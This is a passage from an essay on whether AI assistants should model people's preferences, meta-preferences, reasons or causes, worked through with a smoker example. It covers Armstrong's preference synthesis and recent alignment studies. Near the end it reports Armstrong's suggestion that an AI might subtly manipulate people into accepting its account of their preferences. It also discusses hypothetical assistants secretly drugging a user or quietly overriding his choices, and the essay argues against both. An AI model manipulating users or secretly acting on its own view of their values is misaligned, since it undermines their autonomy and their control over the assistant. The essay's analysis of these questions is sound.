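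Designers who hold the meta-preference view would also record his wish and give it a weight. Suppose the wish has a strength of 3 on the same scale. If it counts in full, abstaining wins by 0.8 and the assistant stops buying cigarettes. If it counts for half, smoking still wins by 0.7. The designers can't infer this weight from his smoking record, so they have to ask him or choose it for him. The assistant could also act on the wish in the wrong way, because he wants to lose the craving, and booking him into a clinic would be closer to that than not buying cigarettes. And the wish may deserve little weight. An assistant that trusted all such wishes would also help the man whose church taught him to be disgusted by his attraction to other men try to get rid of that attraction.

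To build a reasons model, the designers would ask him for his reasons to smoke and to abstain. Suppose he says that cigarettes relieve the stress of his job but damage his health. Let r be the weight he gives to the relief and h the weight he gives to the damage, and score abstaining 0. His behaviour shows only that r − h = 2.2. He would smoke equally often whether he cared a little about both (r = 3.2, h = 1) or a great deal about both (r = 12.2, h = 10).

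The difference appears when someone offers him a nicotine patch that gives half the relief and does no damage. If he cares a little, the patch scores 1.6 and a cigarette 2.2, and by the same formula he picks the patch about 35% of the time. If he cares a great deal, the patch scores 6.1 and a cigarette still scores 2.2, so he picks the patch 98% of the time. An assistant that knew his reasons could therefore suggest something he has never bought. But it would go wrong if he had made the reasons up. He may say he smokes because of stress when it is really habit, because stress sounds better, and then neither a patch nor a quieter job will make much difference.

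An assistant using a causal model such as Worley's would look for what drives the craving. Perhaps he smokes mainly after coffee, and on the tenth day he works from home, away from a colleague who goes out for a cigarette at eleven. The assistant could order tea and suggest more days at home. This model may be the most useful of the four for helping him stop, but it gives the least guidance on whether he should, and a tobacco company could use the same findings to sell him more cigarettes. It also doesn't distinguish causes he would gladly lose from causes he would miss. If the colleague is his closest friend, more days at home might cut his smoking but make his life worse.

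### Many goals, one pattern of behaviour

It is natural to hope that watching the man for longer would show which model is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it would not be enough. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R, which scores what he wants, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all his biases. An observer sees only the result, his policy π:

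p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it is given.

At least three pairs therefore fit the smoker perfectly. He may want to smoke and pursue that aim sensibly, want to abstain but always do the opposite of what would serve his aims, or want nothing and smoke mechanically. The formula for noisy choice has the same problem once we add a number b for how reliably he acts on his preferences, which makes the probability 1/(1 + exp(−bd)). His record then fixes only the product, bd = 2.2. If b is 1, d is 2.2 as before. If b is 10, d is 0.22 and he hardly cares either way. If b is −1, d is −2.2, and he would rather abstain but usually fails to.

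Observing a person in more situations can resolve some ambiguities about his goals, but not this one, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. They also show that if an AI system knows nothing about a person's reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

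When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output the planner and the reward function. But the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, since a programmer could construct them from the policy with a few extra instructions. A programmer could just as easily turn a sensible pair into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of both parts.

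A sensible account of a person is long because it has to describe that person's particular biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include measurements like these for every bias. The claim that a sensible account must be long is supported by evidence but has not been proved, and the claims about simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

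If the smoker says he wishes he didn't want to smoke, that is behaviour too, and a planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want would fit his words equally well. Designers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, for example that people usually mean what they say or that an addict's choices are a poor guide to his aims. Everyone makes assumptions like these about other people, and people's assumptions agree often enough for ordinary life.

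They don't always agree, and people can't settle the matter just by assessing their own rationality. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested people on a well-known puzzle about gambles, the participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The choice model isn't neutral, since anyone who concludes that d is 2.2 has already assumed that b is 1. This doesn't show that the model is worse than the other three.

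### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong responds by stating the assumptions openly and building on them. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode on his research agenda, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describes a method in which the AI system does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions and the procedure for combining the results.

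The main assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models. A partial preference compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, as when someone thinks "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Armstrong admits that no natural fact requires us to call these states preferences. But the proof about behaviour doesn't apply to them, because they are part of how the brain works rather than patterns in what people do.

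Nobody has enough partial preferences in mind at one moment to describe all their goals. The system would have to find the rest by asking the person short, non-leading hypothetical questions, or by predicting their answers. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to cover new situations, give each a weight and add them up. Armstrong expects most conflicts between preferences to end in a compromise. For example, a kind man with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent video games.

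Meta-preferences adjust the weights of other preferences. Suppose the smoker's preference for smoking over abstaining has a weight of 6, and his preference for being healthy at sixty has a weight of 5, so smoking outweighs health. If he strongly wishes that cigarettes mattered less to him, the system might halve the first weight to 3, and health would then outweigh smoking. If the wish is weak and reduces the weight by only a tenth, to 5.4, smoking still outweighs health. Some people also have preferences about the procedure itself. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more than they usually would.

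The resulting utility function describes what this person wants, and Armstrong doesn't claim the person ought to want it. The procedure corrects factual mistakes. If someone wants to marry a woman only because he wrongly believes she would make him happy, the system counts his preference for happiness and steers him away from her. But if he is selfish or bigoted, his utility function will reflect that.

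Armstrong put the chance that this approach could lead to safe AI at 10% or a little more. One of several unsolved problems he listed is that people dislike being told what they want. If a machine told them "this is what you really prefer", many would reject the answer just because it came from a machine. That reaction is itself a preference about the synthesis, which the synthesis can hardly satisfy.

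Meta-preferences may also be too scarce or too easily swayed to settle conflicts between a person's preferences. In the post *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong imagines someone who doesn't want to live past a hundred, but who will want, in every year of her life, to live until the next. Asking which preference she would like to win may not help, because Armstrong argues that meta-preferences are often unformed and depend on how one puts the question. Suppose one philosopher would persuade her to follow her long-term preferences and another her short-term ones, and whichever she meets first will convince her for good. An AI system that manages her diary and tries to satisfy her preferences has to choose which philosopher she meets first, and so chooses which preferences she will follow.

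Some readers denied that she contradicts herself. She can consistently want to live until next year and not want to live past a hundred, and if she decides otherwise at ninety-nine, that is an ordinary change of mind. This is a good reply about the example, but the system still has to decide which philosopher she meets. Another reader suggested telling her that her view will depend on the meeting and asking what she makes of that. This seems the most respectful option, but she may have no opinion at that level either, and may then pick one up from how the system explains the choice.

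Asking only short, neutral questions reduces this influence but doesn't remove it, since a question can create a preference. Armstrong's method can still handle people who have no meta-preferences. It would give the farmer who has never thought about what he wants to want a utility function based on his first-order preferences and the designers' default rules. If only meta-preferences were values, a model of his values would be empty.

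### What alignment researchers have measured

Few researchers in AI alignment say which of these things they are trying to model. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss human values, so their first list of questions left out whether each paper defined the term. In 82% of the papers, preferences were used as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles.

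These figures partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started with four influential papers on training AI systems from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those that were about values. A sample that began with philosophers would probably contain more definitions and fewer preferences. The readers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Their kappa was 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, though the general pattern is believable.

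The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, explains much of the reliance on preferences. People compare pairs of a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The scores commonly come from the same formula as the smoker's utilities, so if people choose a flattering answer over a frank one nine times in ten, the flattering answer scores 2.2 points higher. The gap is the same whether each person chooses flattery nine times in ten or nine people in ten always choose it and the tenth can't stand it.

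In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues tried another way to collect values, which they defined as criteria people attend to when they choose. They tested the method, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 Americans representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a chatbot might receive. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and in the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

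OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. When someone offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to in making them. It then wrote a card describing the value, which the participant could correct. The process produced a card for 97% of participants.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, for example from listing different points of view to helping a person put her own understanding into words. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and noted the circumstances in which it applied. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

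To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so an arrow counted for more if it came from a highly ranked value. On the abortion question, the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers took this as a sign that the method can bring out experience without anyone appointing experts. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

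About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. These results are good evidence that people will accept such a procedure, but weaker evidence that the cards described what they cared about. GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, and the stories were meant to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the writing was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the experiment couldn't test whether such a model would behave better.

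A year later, in *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and a larger group argued for building richer models of value into institutions as well as AI systems. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, took a simpler approach to learning more than comparisons can show. They studied instructions, each a few sentences long, that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries had written for an AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of people mentioned any other single value. But people meant different things by "truthful". Some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted the model to tell them things even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect.

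Many of the instructions, such as never to sound human unless asked to, had conditions that people can't express by choosing between two answers. Of the 15% of people who raised whether the model should sound human, 57% were in favour and 33% against.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that values differ from preferences and rank above them, so people might adjust an AI model to their liking as long as they respect their community's values. They say the usual kind of human feedback doesn't distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing liking. But they don't apply the distinction in their own results, where they list politeness and social justice together and often use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably. Their ranking also differs from the one in the meta-preference view, because it puts shared rules above private likings, while the smoker's wish and his craving are both private.

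They also checked 50 of the workers' conversations with AI models. Twelve of the AI answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the person chose the answer with the most errors. Two cases are weak evidence, but they illustrate how people who ask for truth can reward other qualities in an answer. Someone who saw only the choices might conclude that these workers cared little about accuracy, when they probably hadn't noticed the errors.

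The written answers also have weaknesses. People typically spent 13 minutes on the whole survey, so they wrote whatever came to mind first. Someone who takes politeness for granted may not mention it.

### When a system changes what people want

An assistant that talks to the smoker every day can change his wants, not just describe them. Franklin and colleagues argue that any plan to have AI satisfy human preferences is futile if it ignores this possibility. Services that recommend songs or videos learn from what a person clicks on, and their recommendations affect what she comes to like and therefore what she clicks on next. The companies behind these services usually want more viewing or more sales, and pursuing those goals can change her tastes even if nobody intends any particular change.

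Suppose a chatbot talks the smoker out of his wish to stop, and he now smokes contentedly. If his goals are whatever he chooses, he has lost nothing, because he still smokes on nine days in ten. On the meta-preference view, he has lost what he valued. On a reasons view, how the chatbot persuaded him matters. If it gave him false figures about lung cancer, it misled him about something he cares about. But if he is ninety and it persuaded him, truthfully, that stopping would now gain him very little, he may have learned something. A purely causal model would show that one influence on his behaviour had gone, but judging whether that was good or bad would require a further standard.

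Now suppose the assistant secretly puts a harmless drug in his coffee and the craving disappears. He is worse off judged by his old choices, since he no longer gets something he regularly chose, but not judged by his new ones. His wish has come true, yet he could reasonably be furious, just as someone might refuse to be hypnotised into loving opera. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish permissible change from manipulation. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who thinks hidden influences interfere with a person's autonomy because she can't correctly understand why she has the preferences they produce. On his view, drugging the coffee would be wrong even though the man is healthier for it. A 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act had a narrower rule prohibiting subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm.

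Franklin and colleagues argue that settling such cases by asking what he would want if he were calm, well informed and free from pressure relies on meta-preferences too. Some people think they are most themselves when they are in love or angry, and may not want their calmest self to decide for them.

Armstrong's proposal shows how hard it is to draw the line. Because people tend to reject any account of their preferences that a machine gives them, he suggests that an AI system with a safe account might subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader asked why the system shouldn't let people make their own changes, even capricious ones, and learn from the results. That seems better, at least where mistakes do little harm. If people strongly prefer not to be manipulated, an accurate account of their preferences should include that, so manipulating them into accepting the account would violate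 it.

### The case for modelling preferences alone

Designers have good reasons to stick to preferences. Choices are plentiful and easy to record, and anyone can test a model of them by checking whether it predicts the next choice. Franklin and colleagues report that recommendation services have largely stopped using people's own ratings because past behaviour was a better predictor of what people did. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who are critical of training on comparisons, accept that it led to answers that people like better and to fewer harmful ones. By contrast, there is no agreed test of whether a values card or a weight for the smoker's wish is correct.

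Paternalism is a more serious worry. Someone has to decide when the smoker's choices don't count, and that may be a company with something to sell or an official who dislikes smoking. The smoker may have complained about his habit for years without wanting anyone to intervene. If the assistant quietly stopped buying cigarettes because it had worked out what he truly valued, he would be right to object, especially if it had relied on a chance remark. A designer who leaves the smoker's choices alone at least avoids claiming to know him better than he knows himself.

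This argument is strongest where a wrong guess about someone's deeper values would do more damage than a wrong guess about their choices. It works very well for the woman who likes pistachio. She has no wish to like anything else, so an assistant would have no good reason to order vanilla to improve her. The argument is weaker for someone who asks for help resisting a preference. If the smoker tells the assistant not to order cigarettes even if he begs for them, and he later begs, the assistant has to override one of his two decisions. Designers still have to choose which one it overrides, even if they say that they only respect preferences.

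Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's libertarian paternalism offers a partial solution. Franklin and colleagues describe it as guiding people towards goals they already have, without coercion or financial incentives. The assistant could put nicotine gum at the top of the shopping list and leave cigarettes further down. The smoker would still be free to buy cigarettes, but someone would have to decide that stopping is his goal and smoking is only his habit.

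Often the assistant could ask the smoker what to do. On Sunday he might tell it to wait a day before ordering any cigarettes, and to order them if he still wants them then. When he asks for cigarettes on Monday evening, the delay will probably annoy him. He can still walk to the shop, or cancel the rule for future orders. But he made the rule himself, and the assistant can follow it without working out his true values.
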